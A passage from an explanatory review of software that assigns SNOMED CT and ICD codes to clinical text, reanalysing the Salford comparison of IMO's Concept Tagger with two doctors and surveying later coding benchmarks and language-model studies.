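Averaged over the two doctors, 88% of single-finding lines matched exactly and 93% were within one step. For multi-finding lines, the averages were 21% and 43%. The two doctors gave identical code sets on 82% of single-finding lines but on only one of 12 multi-finding lines. All the multi-finding percentages are very imprecise because the samples are small. For example, Coder B's 40% is six lines out of 15.

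### Which lines count as single-finding

The software did best on single-finding lines, coding 91% of them within one step, which the article calls comparable to the doctors' 93%. But the two percentages cover different lines, because a line counts as single-finding only if both code sets being compared contain exactly one code. If the software adds a wrong code to a simple line, that line moves to the multi-finding group, so the error doesn't lower the 91%.

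This happened with a line about a heart attack and narrowed coronary arteries. The panel and both doctors gave it one code and the software gave it three, so the researchers counted it as single-finding when they scored the doctors and multi-finding when they scored the software. The group sizes show that this happened with other lines too. At least 85 lines had one code in the gold standard, but the software's single-finding group has only 79. Even if all three lines it lost for lack of a valid code were among the 85, at least three others must have left the group because the software returned too many codes.

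The software had 72 single-finding answers within one step. Dividing these by 85 instead of 79 gives 85%, or 88% if its three multi-finding answers within one step should also be counted, compared with 92% for Coder A. This correction is rough because the preprint doesn't list the results line by line. The rates for all lines, 76% for the software and 86% for the doctors, don't need this correction, so they are the better comparison.

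The same definition makes multi-finding text look harder to code than it is. If one code set has a single code and the other has two, they can't match exactly, and the line counts as multi-finding. The very low match rates in that group are therefore partly due to simple text that somebody gave too many codes. Del-Pinto and colleagues recommend that doctors write one diagnosis per line. This may well help, but a fair test would sort the lines by their wording before anyone coded them.

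According to the preprint, a hospital can't use the software only on single-finding lines, because nobody knows which lines those are until someone has coded them. The hospital could trust the software whenever it returns one code, but the published figures don't give the accuracy of that rule, because lines where the software returned one code and the panel assigned two are counted in the multi-finding group.

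### Comparing the same lines in pairs

The 62% comes from a small sample. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 52% to 71%. The interval for coder A's 74% runs from 65% to 82%. These intervals overlap, but the people and the software coded the same lines, so a line-by-line comparison is a more sensitive test of whether the software could be as accurate as coder A. It removes the luck of getting an easy or a hard sample. The preprint's appendix has the counts needed for this comparison.

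| | Software exact | Software not exact |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A exact | 55 | 16 |
| Coder A not exact | 4 | 21 |
| Coder B exact | 56 | 23 |
| Coder B not exact | 3 | 15 |

Lines that both coders got right, or both got wrong, don't help to decide which is better, so a sign test uses only the lines where one was exact and the other wasn't. Of the 20 such lines for coder A and the software, coder A was exact on 16 and the software on four. If the two were equally accurate, each line would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 1.2% of the time. For coder B and the software, the split is 23 to 3, and one at least that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times.

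Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the software's lower exact-match rate, but the size of the gap is much less certain. On these lines, coder A's rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than the software's (95% confidence interval about 4 to 21), and coder B's was 21 points higher (11 to 30). These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats all lines as independent. Some came from the same letter, and common diagnoses are likely to recur across patients.

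The two doctors also differed, but by less. Coder B alone matched the panel's code exactly on 14 lines, and coder A alone on seven. A split at least that uneven would occur about 19% of the time between equally good coders, so the data don't establish that coder B was better.

The evidence that the software was less accurate than the human coders is weaker when near misses count as correct. On 11 lines, coder A was within one step of the panel's code and the software was not, while on five lines only the software was. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 21% of the time. For coder B the split was 18 lines to five, and one at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The software was less accurate than coder B even by this more lenient standard, but it may have been about as accurate as coder A.

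The article also understates how often the software was exact when a human coder was. Del-Pinto and colleagues put this at almost 60% of examples. The preprint gives the calculation as 55 out of 97, but 97 is meant to be the total number of lines compared, including those where the human coder was wrong. In the paired counts, coder A was exact on 71 of these lines, and the software was also exact on 55 of them, or 77%. For coder B, the figure was 56 of 79, or 71%.

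The article is right that the doctors were exact on nearly all the lines the software got right. Of the 59 lines the software got exactly right in its comparison with each doctor, coder A was also exact on 55 and coder B on 56. The software rarely had the correct code when a doctor did not. Coder A missed 25 lines in each comparison, of which the software had the gold-standard code for four and coder B for 14. On all seven lines where coder A was more than three steps from the gold-standard code, the software was too.

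When a doctor and the software chose the same codes, those codes were usually right. Coder A and the software gave identical code sets on 61 lines, and the panel chose the same codes for 55 of them (90%). For coder B, the panel agreed on 56 of 59 such lines (95%). Where coder A and the software disagreed, coder A matched the panel on 16 lines, the software matched it on four, and neither did on 15. A second person who checked only the disagreements would therefore have found most of coder A's errors, but would have missed the six that the software also made.

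### A panel that had seen the human codes

All these counts depend on the gold standard, and two of the five panel members who wrote it were the doctors whose coding was later scored against it. The panel could see both doctors' codes but not the software's. If several codes were defensible, the doctors' choices were already under discussion, and the doctors were there to explain them. The software's choice could become the gold standard only if someone on the panel thought of it independently.

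The panel mostly chose from the two coders' answers. It kept 65 of the 71 code sets that the coders agreed on. On the 26 lines where they differed, it chose one coder's exact answer 21 times, or 81%. In the ASSESS CT experiment, where separate experts wrote the reference codes, the figure was 54%. The ASSESS CT text was harder, so the difference doesn't prove favouritism, but it does show how closely the Salford gold standard followed the two coders it was used to score.

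The result for coder A could change if the panel had decided a few lines differently. On eight of the 16 lines where only coder A was exact, the software was within one step, so the panel might most easily have accepted its code there. If the panel had preferred the software's code on just two of the 16 lines, the split would have been 14 to 6, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. For coder B, the panel would have had to decide five lines differently before chance could plausibly explain the difference.

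Del-Pinto and colleagues also compared the software directly with each doctor, without using the panel, on all the lines where both had given a valid code (347 for coder A and 356 for coder B). The software gave the same codes as each doctor on 62% of lines, while the doctors agreed with each other on 73% of their shared lines. The panel therefore did not create the gap, but it may have widened it, because the gap was 11 points here and 16 points in the main result. Some of the difference between the two gaps would occur even with a perfectly fair panel, because a doctor who is sometimes wrong is a less accurate standard for judging both the software and the other doctor.

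Even this check may favour the doctors, because they had the same specialty and followed the same written guideline. The software used IMO's mapping, so some of its apparent errors may only reflect different conventions.

A better design would exclude the coders from the panel and give it all three code sets in random order, without names. The existing data would allow this, but other researchers would need permission from the hospital and its NHS trust to use them.

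### The vendor's involvement

IMO, which sells the software, funded the start of the study under a project called IMO-Salford Automation of Clinical Coding and provided technical support. It also employs Andrew Kanter, one of the study's ten authors. Public research funders and the Nuffield Foundation, a charity, provided later funding.

The relationship continued after the experiment. IMO Health's *Case study*, a marketing page, describes how Manchester researchers used the company's terminology to identify patients who needed to shield from COVID-19. It quotes two of the Salford authors, Meghna Jani and Goran Nenadic, and Nenadic says the product spared the team a slower and possibly less accurate way of looking up codes. The group also has interests outside IMO. Nenadic is the contact for a University of Manchester project developing its own software to extract information from outpatient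 letters, according to the Health Research Authority's *Low risk, high quality structured data from outpatient letters (HIPS)*.

The panel's composition favoured the doctors, while the funding gave the researchers a reason to favour the software. We can't assume that these two biases cancel out. The published percentages match the counts in the appendix, which is some reassurance about the arithmetic. The one clear error, "almost 60%", went against the vendor. The funding is more likely to have influenced the choice of task and the wording of the conclusions. The researchers tested short diagnosis lists, ignored qualifiers and excluded vague lines, all of which make coding easier. They had sound reasons for these choices, but the preprint's conclusion that the software "performed nearly as well as humans" applies only to that task. Even then, it fits the near misses better than the exact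 matches.

### One clinic and one release

All the letters came from one department of one hospital. The lists included conditions from outside rheumatology, since patients often have several illnesses, but joint and connective tissue diseases were overrepresented. Doctors in other departments may use different abbreviations or put more into each line. IMO's dictionary may also cover some specialties better than others, which can't be tested with letters from a single clinic.

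The human scores also depend on who did the coding. The coders were specialists who had received initial training from SNOMED International and were reading the kind of notes they write themselves. A professional coder who knows the terminology better but has less medical knowledge might do better or worse. If a hospital's realistic alternative to software is a general coding department, 78% may be the wrong figure to compare the software with.

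The researchers scored everyone with the January 2017 international release of SNOMED CT. Editors add, retire and move concepts with each release, so the best available code for a line can change, and so can the distance between two concepts. Shoulder tendinitis is two steps below "disorder of tendon of shoulder region" only because that release has a concept between them, "tendinitis and/or tenosynovitis of the shoulder region". Without it, the same answer could have been one step away and counted as a closer match. Distances also differ between national versions of ICD-10. Schneider and colleagues note that cancer of the head of the pancreas is six levels deep in the German version and four in the American one. To compare a newer program with Concept Tagger on near misses, researchers would have to score both with the same release.

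## Whether clinicians find the codes acceptable

Del-Pinto and colleagues also had the Salford panel judge the meaning of each code set, because a code that differs from the gold standard can still convey everything in the original line to a doctor, and one only a step away can fail to convey the diagnosis. The panel found 98% of the doctors' code sets and 88% of the software's at least acceptable. Unacceptable code sets were about five times as common from the software.

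### The three ratings

The panel rated a code set Good if it captured the clinical findings "to a high level", but a Good set can still omit part of the diagnosis. The article's example of a Good set is for "Seronegative psoriatic pattern arthropathy (plantar fasciitis, Achilles tendonitis)", a joint disease with inflammation in the sole of the foot and the heel. The set has one code each for seronegative arthritis, plantar fasciitis and Achilles tendinitis, but none that refers to psoriasis.

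Codes were rated Acceptable if they conveyed the main clinical intent of the line, even if some were missing, too broad, too narrow, inferred or wrong. The example is "Left side perineal tenosynovitis", for which the coder recorded only tenosynovitis, inflammation of the sheath around a tendon, and left out where it was. "Perineal" is presumably a slip for "peroneal", the name of tendons that run past the outer ankle.

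The panel rated codes "Not acceptable" if they failed to capture the clinical intent, such as "disorder of colon" for "Mild colitis". Colitis is inflammation of the colon, but the broader code would also cover a polyp or a tumour.

The definition of Acceptable is generous. A code set could pass even if it contained an inferred diagnosis, which the coding guideline had prohibited. It could also pass with a false diagnosis, as long as the main diagnosis was there. The 88% therefore doesn't show how often the software would record a disease the patient doesn't have.

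### How the doctors and the software did

The panel rated all 102 gold-standard lines for each coder. The preprint's appendix gives the counts.

| | Good | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | 85 (83%) | 15 (15%) | 2 (2%) |
| Coder B | 89 (87%) | 10 (10%) | 3 (3%) |
| Software | 76 (75%) | 14 (14%) | 12 (12%) |

The five-to-one ratio is imprecise because the doctors had only five failures between them. The software's failure rate is also uncertain (95% confidence interval about 7% to 19%). But a line-by-line comparison makes it unlikely that the software was as reliable as either doctor. On 11 lines coder A's codes passed and the software's did not, and the reverse happened on one. For coder B the split was 10 to 1. Equally reliable coders would produce splits at least this uneven about 0.6% and 1.2% of the time, respectively.

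The panel also rejected a larger share of the software's misses than of the doctors'. Together, the doctors had 50 code sets that didn't match the gold standard exactly, counting those with no valid finding code, and the panel rejected five (10%). The software had 41, and the panel rejected 12 (29%).

The panel rated the software's code Not acceptable on seven lines where it rated coder A's code Good, and on nine where it rated coder B's code Good. The reverse happened only on "Mild colitis", where coder A chose "disorder of colon" and the software chose "colitis", which the panel rated Good. Any doctor knows what colitis is, so coder A probably made a slip or stopped searching too early. The line also suits a program that looks up phrases in a dictionary, because the diagnosis is a single common word.

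On five lines, the panel rejected one doctor's codes but rated the other's Good or Acceptable. The software's codes were usable on only two of those five lines, and the panel also rejected them on nine lines that both doctors had coded at least acceptably. On this small sample, a second doctor would have been a much better safeguard than the software.

Del-Pinto and colleagues also report that a doctor and the software received the same rating on 75% of lines, on average. Good ratings were so common that about 65% of lines would have matched even if the software's ratings had been unrelated to the doctors'. The lines that doctors find hard are therefore a weak guide to where the software will fail.

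### Distance as a substitute for a panel

Having five doctors discuss software's output one line at a time takes a lot of their time. Once a gold standard exists, a computer can calculate every code set's distance from it almost instantly, and Del-Pinto and colleagues conclude that this distance is "a good proxy" for the panel's ratings. On average, better-rated code sets were closer to the gold standard. For each rating, the table shows the share of code sets that were no further from the gold standard than the distance on the left.

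| Distance from the gold standard | Good | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Within one step | 91% | 43% | 20% |
| Within two steps | 94% | 60% | 53% |
| Within three steps | 96% | 69% | 60% |

Much of this relationship comes from the exact matches. The panel rated all of them Good, which it was almost bound to do because it had chosen those codes itself. To be a useful proxy, distance must separate harmless misses from harmful ones, and it does this poorly. Nearly a third of Acceptable code sets were more than three steps away, and a fifth of the Not acceptable ones were within one step.

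That last figure represents only three code sets. The panel rated 17 as Not acceptable, but the published percentages fit a total of 15. The other two probably had no valid finding code to measure a distance from. Ten code sets across the three coders lacked a valid finding code, so the panel seems to have accepted the other eight. A doctor can often guess the diagnosis from a procedure code, but a database search for that diagnosis would miss the patient.

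The table above shows the distances for each rating, but an evaluator without a panel knows only the distance and wants to predict the rating. The estimates below do this by combining the published percentages with the counts in the appendix.

| Distance from the gold standard | Code sets | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 215 | 0 |
| Up to one step | 29 | 3 (10%) |
| More than one, up to three steps | 29 | 6 (21%) |
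| More than three steps | 23 | 6 (26%) |

More distant code sets were more likely to be unacceptable, but the panel passed about three-quarters of even the most distant ones. Rejecting every code set more than one step away would catch 12 of the 15 unacceptable ones, but would also reject 40 that the panel had passed. Rejecting only those more than three steps away would reduce the number wrongly rejected to 17, but would catch only six of the unacceptable ones.

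Distance from the gold standard may be good enough to compare two programs over many lines, where its errors partly cancel out. But a hospital can't use it to choose which codes to check by hand, because it is wrong about too many individual lines and new letters have no gold standard to measure from.

### What one step can lose

Steps to broader codes differ in how much meaning they remove, even along a single path. The first step up from "shoulder tendinitis" leads to a code that adds only inflammation of the tendon's sheath, so nothing is lost for most purposes. The second leads to "disorder of tendon of shoulder region", which doesn't specify inflammation and also covers a torn tendon. The software gave this code for "shoulder tendonitis", and the panel found it too broad.

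Moving up a single step in the hierarchy loses the same kind of detail for "colitis", which is directly below "disorder of colon", a term that doesn't specify inflammation.

These examples suggest that the panel cared more about the type of disease than its location. It accepted "tenosynovitis" without a location but objected to "disorder of colon" and "disorder of tendon of shoulder region", which kept the location but lost the inflammation. Three examples can't establish a rule, but a measure that penalized losing the disease process more than losing the site might match doctors' ratings better than counting steps does.

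Large distances can be misleading too, especially on lines with several codes. When a doctor's codes were exact and the software's were more than three steps away, the software had usually assigned too many codes or too few. The panel could still rate such a set Acceptable if the main diagnosis was right.

An evaluator can also grade near misses by the level of detail a user needs. *Mapping Free-Text Emergency Department Diagnoses to ICD-10 Codes* (Hartka, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) used 90 free-text diagnoses from Scottish emergency departments. Three physicians independently assigned the reference codes, and a fourth settled disagreements. A program converted each diagnosis and each ICD-10 description into a list of numbers, then chose the description closest in meaning to the diagnosis.

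| Part of the code that had to match | Physicians | Software |
|---|---|---|
| First character | 93–96% | 89% |
| First two characters | 91–92% | 86% |
| First three characters | 88–90% | 83% |
| Full code | 76–79% | 68% |

In ICD-10, the first three characters give the category of disease, such as I50 for heart failure. Someone who only wants to count heart failure cases can ignore the rest, and on those three characters the software was five to seven percentage points behind the physicians instead of eight to eleven. Nobody rated whether the codes were acceptable, but each row corresponds to a level of detail that somebody might need, whereas three steps in SNOMED CT do not.

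### Who did the rating

Coders A and B sat on the Salford panel, so they were judging their own codes alongside the software's. Neither the article nor the preprint mentions blinding the panel to the source of each code set. Blinding A and B would have been difficult anyway, because they might have recognised their own codes. The panel had also written the gold standard, so a member who had argued for one code had some reason to mark down the alternatives.

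The researchers published one rating per code set and did not report how often panel members disagreed about it. Such judgments can be unstable; in the Swedish mapping study, kappa for match ratings was low.

Bias would have had to affect several lines to account for the result. Suppose the panel was too harsh on the software on four of the 11 lines where only coder A passed. Correcting those verdicts would leave a split of 7 to 1, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. For coder B, three such lines would be enough. That much bias is possible in an unblinded panel, though on "Mild colitis" the panel failed one of its own members and preferred the software.

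All but one of the panel were rheumatologists, who may have been strictest about the diseases they treat. Del-Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that a generalist might have accepted the software's code for shoulder tendonitis. But specialists from other departments might have rejected vague heart or lung codes that the rheumatologists accepted, so a different panel wouldn't necessarily have accepted more of the software's codes.

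In 2025, Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, showed that blinded rating is practical. *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* reports a test of nine language models on 500 emergency visits. Each model read the physician's note and described the diagnosis in words. A search then found ten similar descriptions in a database of more than a million hospital records, along with how common each was, and the model chose a code from these. Emergency physicians and two separate AI systems judged the codes without being told whether a model or a clinician had assigned each one.

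Mount Sinai reported that models with the lookup step did better than the physicians' own codes "in many cases". This result favours software more than Salford's did, and blinding may be part of the reason. The systems were also newer, and the human codes came from clinicians at work, while the Salford doctors followed a study guideline. The experiment covered only the main diagnosis of patients well enough to go home, so it avoided the lines with several diagnoses that caused the most trouble at Salford.

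### Acceptable for what

The Salford panel rated the codes without a particular use in mind. Del-Pinto and colleagues note this and advise caution with their percentages, because the same imperfect code might be Good for one purpose and Not acceptable for another. For example, a department looking for patients with one subtype of rheumatoid arthritis needs more specific codes than a researcher looking for everyone with any kind of arthritis.

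In the example of a Good code set, "psoriatic pattern arthropathy" is coded only as the broader seronegative arthritis. A search for arthritis would find this patient, but a search for psoriatic arthritis would not. Even the software's 75% Good rate could therefore be too optimistic for the narrower search, while 88% could be too low for a broad count of joint disease.

Reviewers who know what the codes will be used for can judge whether they suit that purpose. In *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (2025), researchers used recorded diagnoses to fill in missing data for the allostatic load index, a measure of the strain long-term stress puts on the body. A language model suggested search terms, which matched 275 ICD-10 codes in the patients' records. Two clinicians checked whether the terms suited the parts of the index they were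 meant for, and at least one of them endorsed 243 of the codes (88%).

This figure equals Salford's only by coincidence. The clinicians were judging relevance to the index, and approval from either one was enough. They rejected "pulmonary hypertension", a real diagnosis with a valid code, because it wasn't relevant to its part of the index. They also rejected "diabetes insipidus", a disorder of water balance unrelated to blood sugar, which had matched clinicians' own earlier search terms.

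Codes used for payment must meet a different standard. *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* (2025) concerns German procedure codes for removing meningiomas, a type of brain tumour. The researchers graded codes as "sufficient" or "optimal". Professional coders clearly beat the GPT models on both. Surgeons' results were 30% lower for optimal coding than for sufficient coding. They did no better than GPT-4o on optimal coding, and worse than CodeMedic, another GPT system.

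The test covered only procedures in one standardised operation, so the results may not carry over to diagnoses. They do show how much it matters who does the human coding. Doctors supplied the human codes at Salford, and the meningioma results suggest that a doctor may choose adequate codes that a professional coder would improve.

### The right idea with the wrong code

At Salford the panel accepted 29 of the software's 41 inexact code sets, so when the software missed the exact code, it usually still conveyed the main idea, if imperfectly. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern in a very different system, Meta's language model Llama 3 70B, which they trained on artificial patient notes to avoid exposing real records. They write that its predictions frequently "captured the correct clinical intent" even when the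 exact code was wrong.

The researchers give no count for this claim, and their expert review only partly supports it. The experts examined 100 artificial charts about advanced illness, frailty and social circumstances, which a separate automated process had already labelled with ICD-10-CM codes. The experts accepted or rejected those codes, and the researchers scored the model against the accepted ones.

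| What had to match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Exact code | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

The model found most of what it should have, but on an average chart, about six in ten of its codes were outside every category the experts had accepted. Choosing a slightly wrong code for the right condition was not its main problem, since precision rose by only 0.08 when just the category had to match.

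The review method may exaggerate this fault. The experts approved or rejected existing labels, and Cook and colleagues describe no step for adding codes that the labelling process had missed. Such a code counted as an error if the model found it, and didn't lower the model's recall if the model missed it too. In a stricter review, experts would have rated the model's own codes, as the Salford panel did with Concept Tagger's.

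The length of the text probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, because a whole chart gives a program many more chances to add codes than a line from a diagnosis list does.

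## Benchmark tests of coding software

A benchmark is a fixed set of texts with reference codes that anyone can use to score a program in the same way. Benchmarks cover more text and more programs than the Salford experiment did. But people usually only write the reference codes and are not scored themselves, so benchmarks are more useful for ranking programs than for measuring how close any of them comes to a human coder.

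### Early results

In 2010, Stanfill and colleagues reviewed 113 evaluations of automated coding and concluded that neither the systems nor the results generalised to other settings. *A hierarchical method to automatically encode Chinese diagnoses through semantic similarity estimation* reports that precision in that review ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%, and recall from over 20% to nearly 100%. The studies used different documents, classifications and measures of success. The Chinese program had an F1 of 0.91, but it coded only short diagnoses, which the paper describes as easier to code than discharge summaries.

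General-purpose language models did badly at first. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave models the official description of a billing code and asked for the code itself. This required only recall of the code, not interpretation of a clinician's wording. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 matched 33.9% of 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes exactly, compared with 18.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo from the same month, 4.8% for Gemini Pro and 1.5% for Llama 2 70B.

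Some of the wrong codes were close in meaning to the correct ones. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024), GPT-4 was given "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction" and returned the code for "nodular prostate".

GPT-4 did much better on codes that hospitals use often. Soroush and Klang, two of the study's physicians, rated its answers on 200 ICD-10-CM codes, sampled to favor common ones, and judged 78% exact or equivalent in meaning. Only 11% of GPT-4's wrong codes were equivalent, so most of the rise from 34% to 78% came from testing more common codes rather than from more lenient marking. A hospital would see accuracy closer to 78% across its daily volume of codes and closer to 34% for rare diseases. The raters agreed only moderately (kappa was 0.60), so the 78% is approximate.

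### Coding discharge summaries in SNOMED CT

*SNOMED CT entity linking challenge* (Davidson, Hardman and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that SNOMED International ran from December 2023 to March 2024. Entrants' programs had to find each phrase that named a clinical concept and attach the right code to it, a task called entity linking. Six annotators with clinical backgrounds labelled 272 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital, making 74,808 annotations of 6,624 different concepts. Entrants trained their programs on 204 of the summaries, and the organisers scored the programs on the other 68.

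The annotators labelled a finding even if the note ruled it out, so a program with a perfect score would attach the code for inflammatory arthritis to Miss Gently's "no evidence of inflammatory arthritis". A high score therefore shows that a program recognises the findings a note mentions, but not that it correctly records which ones the patient has.

The organisers scored entries by overlap, also called intersection over union. For each concept, they compared the characters that the program had linked to it with the characters that the annotators had:

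overlap = characters linked by both / characters linked by either

If the annotators linked the seven characters of "CT head" to the concept for a CT scan of the head, a program that links only "CT" to that concept scores 2/7, or 0.29. A program that links "CT head revealed" to it scores 7/16, or 0.44 (the article misprints this as 2/16). A program that links the right words to a different concept scores 0, even if the two concepts are similar.

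Overlap is a stricter measure than F1. For a single concept, an overlap of 0.5 is equivalent to an F1 of 0.67, so overlap scores can't be compared directly with the F1 scores of other benchmarks.

The final score is the average over all concepts, so a concept that appears once counts as much as one that appears 200 times. The table also gives the winners' scores with each concept weighted by how often it occurs.

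| Entry | Method | Overlap | Weighted overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIRI | Dictionary built from the training notes and outside sources | 0.420 | 0.619 |
| SNOBERT | Two BERT models (small language models that classify text), one to find phrases and one to link them | 0.419 | 0.615 |
| MITEL-UNIUD | Generative language models that choose from retrieved concepts | 0.378 | 0.572 |

The median final entry scored 0.257. The contest showed that a good dictionary could perform about as well as neural networks in early 2024, but not that dictionaries are better, because KIRI's lead over SNOBERT was far too small to be statistically significant.

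Davidson and colleagues concluded that the shortage of labelled examples limited the scores more than the choice of method did. The failures of the three winning programs support this, since all three tended to fail on the same concepts. When the researchers combined them by majority vote, the score rose only to 0.442. The test notes contained 1,288 concepts that never appeared in the training notes. KIRI scored 0.270 on these and 0.526 on the rest, and the neural systems did slightly worse on both. On a quarter of all concepts, all three winners had an overlap above 0.95, but Davidson and colleagues still judged none of the entries fit for clinical decision support.

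### Inconsistent labels

Some of the programs' errors came from inconsistent annotation. The concept "symptom not changed" occurred 20 times in the data, and in 15 of these cases the annotators had attached it to the word "stable". But they had usually linked "stable" and similar phrases to "patient's condition stable", which occurred 206 times and would mean almost the same thing to a clinician. The winning programs learned the common choice and scored zero on "symptom not changed".

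The annotators also had their own labelling habits. Songsiritat (2026), in *SNO-PI*, found that they labelled every occurrence of the abbreviation "pcp" in 32 notes and none in 38 others. A program can't identify from the text which annotator labelled a note, although it can sometimes infer this from the type of phrase.

To estimate how much the six annotators agreed, the organisers gave them all the same note in each weekly batch. Agreement between pairs of annotators averaged 0.85, measured as the share of their combined annotations that both had made, ignoring where each phrase began and ended. Davidson and colleagues treat 0.85 as the highest score a program could achieve.

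The agreement of 0.85 between annotators is better treated as a rough guide to how well software can score than as a hard limit. The organisers settled some disagreements by a vote among three annotators, and a program that learns the majority's habits could match the voted labels more often than two annotators match each other. The figure also seems to pool all annotations, so common phrases dominate it, while the contest score gives rare concepts equal weight. If two annotators disagree more about rare concepts, as seems likely, a person scored by the contest's method would fall below 0.85. The software is therefore probably closer to a human annotator than the published numbers suggest, but nobody can calculate the gap from them.

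### The 2026 leaderboard

The contest has become a permanent benchmark. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Entity Linking AI Benchmark* justifies it by pointing out that most medical AI benchmarks use questions from exams or patients, and very few use real clinical notes. DrivenData, which ran the original contest, also hosts the benchmark.

Hardman, Banks and colleagues (2026) report in *SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge* that reviewers corrected about 4.5% of the annotations, entrants can now train on all 272 summaries, and the organisers score programs on 20 new summaries with about 5,000 annotations. Songsiritat reports these standings as of 18 October 2026.

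| Entry | Overlap | Weighted overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-PI | 0.5387 | 0.6629 |
| Second | 0.4985 | 0.6423 |
| Third | 0.4695 | 0.6273 |
| Fourth | 0.4657 | 0.6165 |
| Super Dictionary (organisers' reference) | 0.4582 | 0.6234 |
| Sixth | 0.4214 | 0.5831 |
| Seventh | 0.4085 | 0.5621 |
| Search plus Qwen3 (organisers' reference) | 0.2321 | 0.2160 |

SNO-PI scores 0.539 on the new notes, and Super Dictionary, which follows KIRI's approach, scores 0.458. KIRI's own score of 0.420, from two years earlier, is not directly comparable because the test notes and some of the labels were different. The gain over the two years is therefore about 0.08, or only 0.04 on the weighted score. Most of the progress has been on rare concepts, so a hospital that mainly codes common ones would notice less of it.

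The test set had only 20 notes, so chance affects the scores. Songsiritat scored SNO-PI on many random samples of 20 notes, and the results had a standard deviation of about 0.014. SNO-PI's lead of 0.040 is probably real, but the third and fourth entries may be no better than Super Dictionary.

SNO-PI first collects every phrase that might name a concept, combining exact matches to SNOMED CT terms, phrases from the training notes and a trained tagger's suggestions. A search program then finds ten candidate concepts for each phrase. Finally, seven models score the ten candidates and the option "none", and SNO-PI averages their scores. Six of the models are BERT-type encoders that predate the current generation of language models. Songsiritat trained them on SNOMED CT's synonyms and hierarchy before training them on labelled notes, so that they could learn concepts that no annotator had used.

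This helps, but rare concepts remain the main problem. In Songsiritat's own tests, when SNO-PI had the right phrase, it chose the same concept as the annotators for 86–89% of mentions whose concept appeared in the training notes and 68% of mentions whose concept did not. Concepts with two or fewer training examples made up 36% of all concepts but accounted for 58% of the remaining shortfall.

Near misses have a smaller effect on scores. The benchmark gives no credit for "renal calculus" (a kidney stone) if the annotators chose "staghorn calculus" (a large, branching one). Songsiritat estimated that choosing perfectly between neighbouring parent and child concepts would add 0.085 to SNO-PI's score. None of the rules written to make those choices helped, because the annotators' own choices had been inconsistent.

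The leaderboard gives almost no information about the large commercial language models, because the organisers run each entry offline, on one graphics processor and within an hour, which excludes any model available only over the internet. The low score of the Qwen3 reference program is not a fair measure of open models either. After Songsiritat trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to score candidates, it was the strongest single model in SNO-PI, though adding it to the other six raised the score only from 0.5352 to 0.5387.

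### Short phrases

Software scores much higher on tests that use short phrases, which most resemble the lines in a diagnosis list. De Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, used 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions that people had typed into a search engine for the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2), which has only about 1,300 categories. For each expression, a search program retrieved candidates from 73,563 phrases with known codes. A language model then had to choose one code or none.

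| Method | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview choosing from search results | 0.874 |
| o3 choosing from search results | 0.873 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental, March 2025) choosing from search results | 0.869 |
| Taking the first search result, with no language model | 0.804 |
| GPT-4o with no search results | 0.427 |

Of the 33 models, 28 scored above 0.8, but the search program alone reached 0.804 (fourth row), so even the best language model added only 0.07. GPT-4o's score rose by 0.27 to 0.31 when it could choose from search results. The retrieval step that *Soroush and colleagues* left out of their test seems to matter more than the choice of model, at least among large models from early 2025.

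The scoring was also lenient, because an expression could have several acceptable codes and the model needed only one of them. "Chest pain", for instance, has separate ICPC-2 codes for pain related to the heart, to the muscles and to breathing, and for unspecified pain. Accepting any of these is reasonable without the patient's notes, but a clinician seeing the patient would have to choose. The F1 score given for each model is also the highest from several runs with search results of different lengths, which slightly inflates all the scores.

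The models often assigned a code when they should have assigned none. Of the wrong codes that de Almeida and colleagues analysed, 35% were for expressions too vague to have a correct code, similar to the lines that the Salford panel excluded. In another 49%, a correct code was on the list but the model chose a different one. Some answers were counted as errors only because the reference coding was incomplete. For "uso de droga" (drug use), the codes for recreational use and for a substance abuse disorder both fit, but the annotators had accepted only one of them.

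*Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in psychiatry, using 79,048 Spanish descriptions written by clinicians. A panel of experts assigned each description one or more of 85 ICD codes. The researchers trained programs on 70% of these entries, tuned them on 15% and tested them on the remaining 15%.

Micro-F1 pools all the coding decisions, so common codes affect it most. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual codes, so a rare code counts as much as a common one such as depression. The best program tested was a fine-tuned version of multilingual E5-large, a model that turns text into lists of numbers. It reached a micro-F1 of 0.866 and a macro-F1 of 0.804, with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.83.

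Simple programs that only count words came close, with a micro-F1 of about 0.84. Most psychiatric descriptions evidently contain a word that indicates the code. In some entries, the clinician had already done the coding by writing an abbreviated ICD code, which Ortega and colleagues replaced with the full name of the diagnosis as their first step. They don't report how many entries contained such codes.

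The best program never correctly predicted four of the 85 codes. Three of those codes had ten or fewer examples, but F32.3, severe depression with psychotic symptoms, had 55. A department could use a program with a micro-F1 of 0.87 and still find none of its patients with F32.3.

### Coding whole notes in ICD-10

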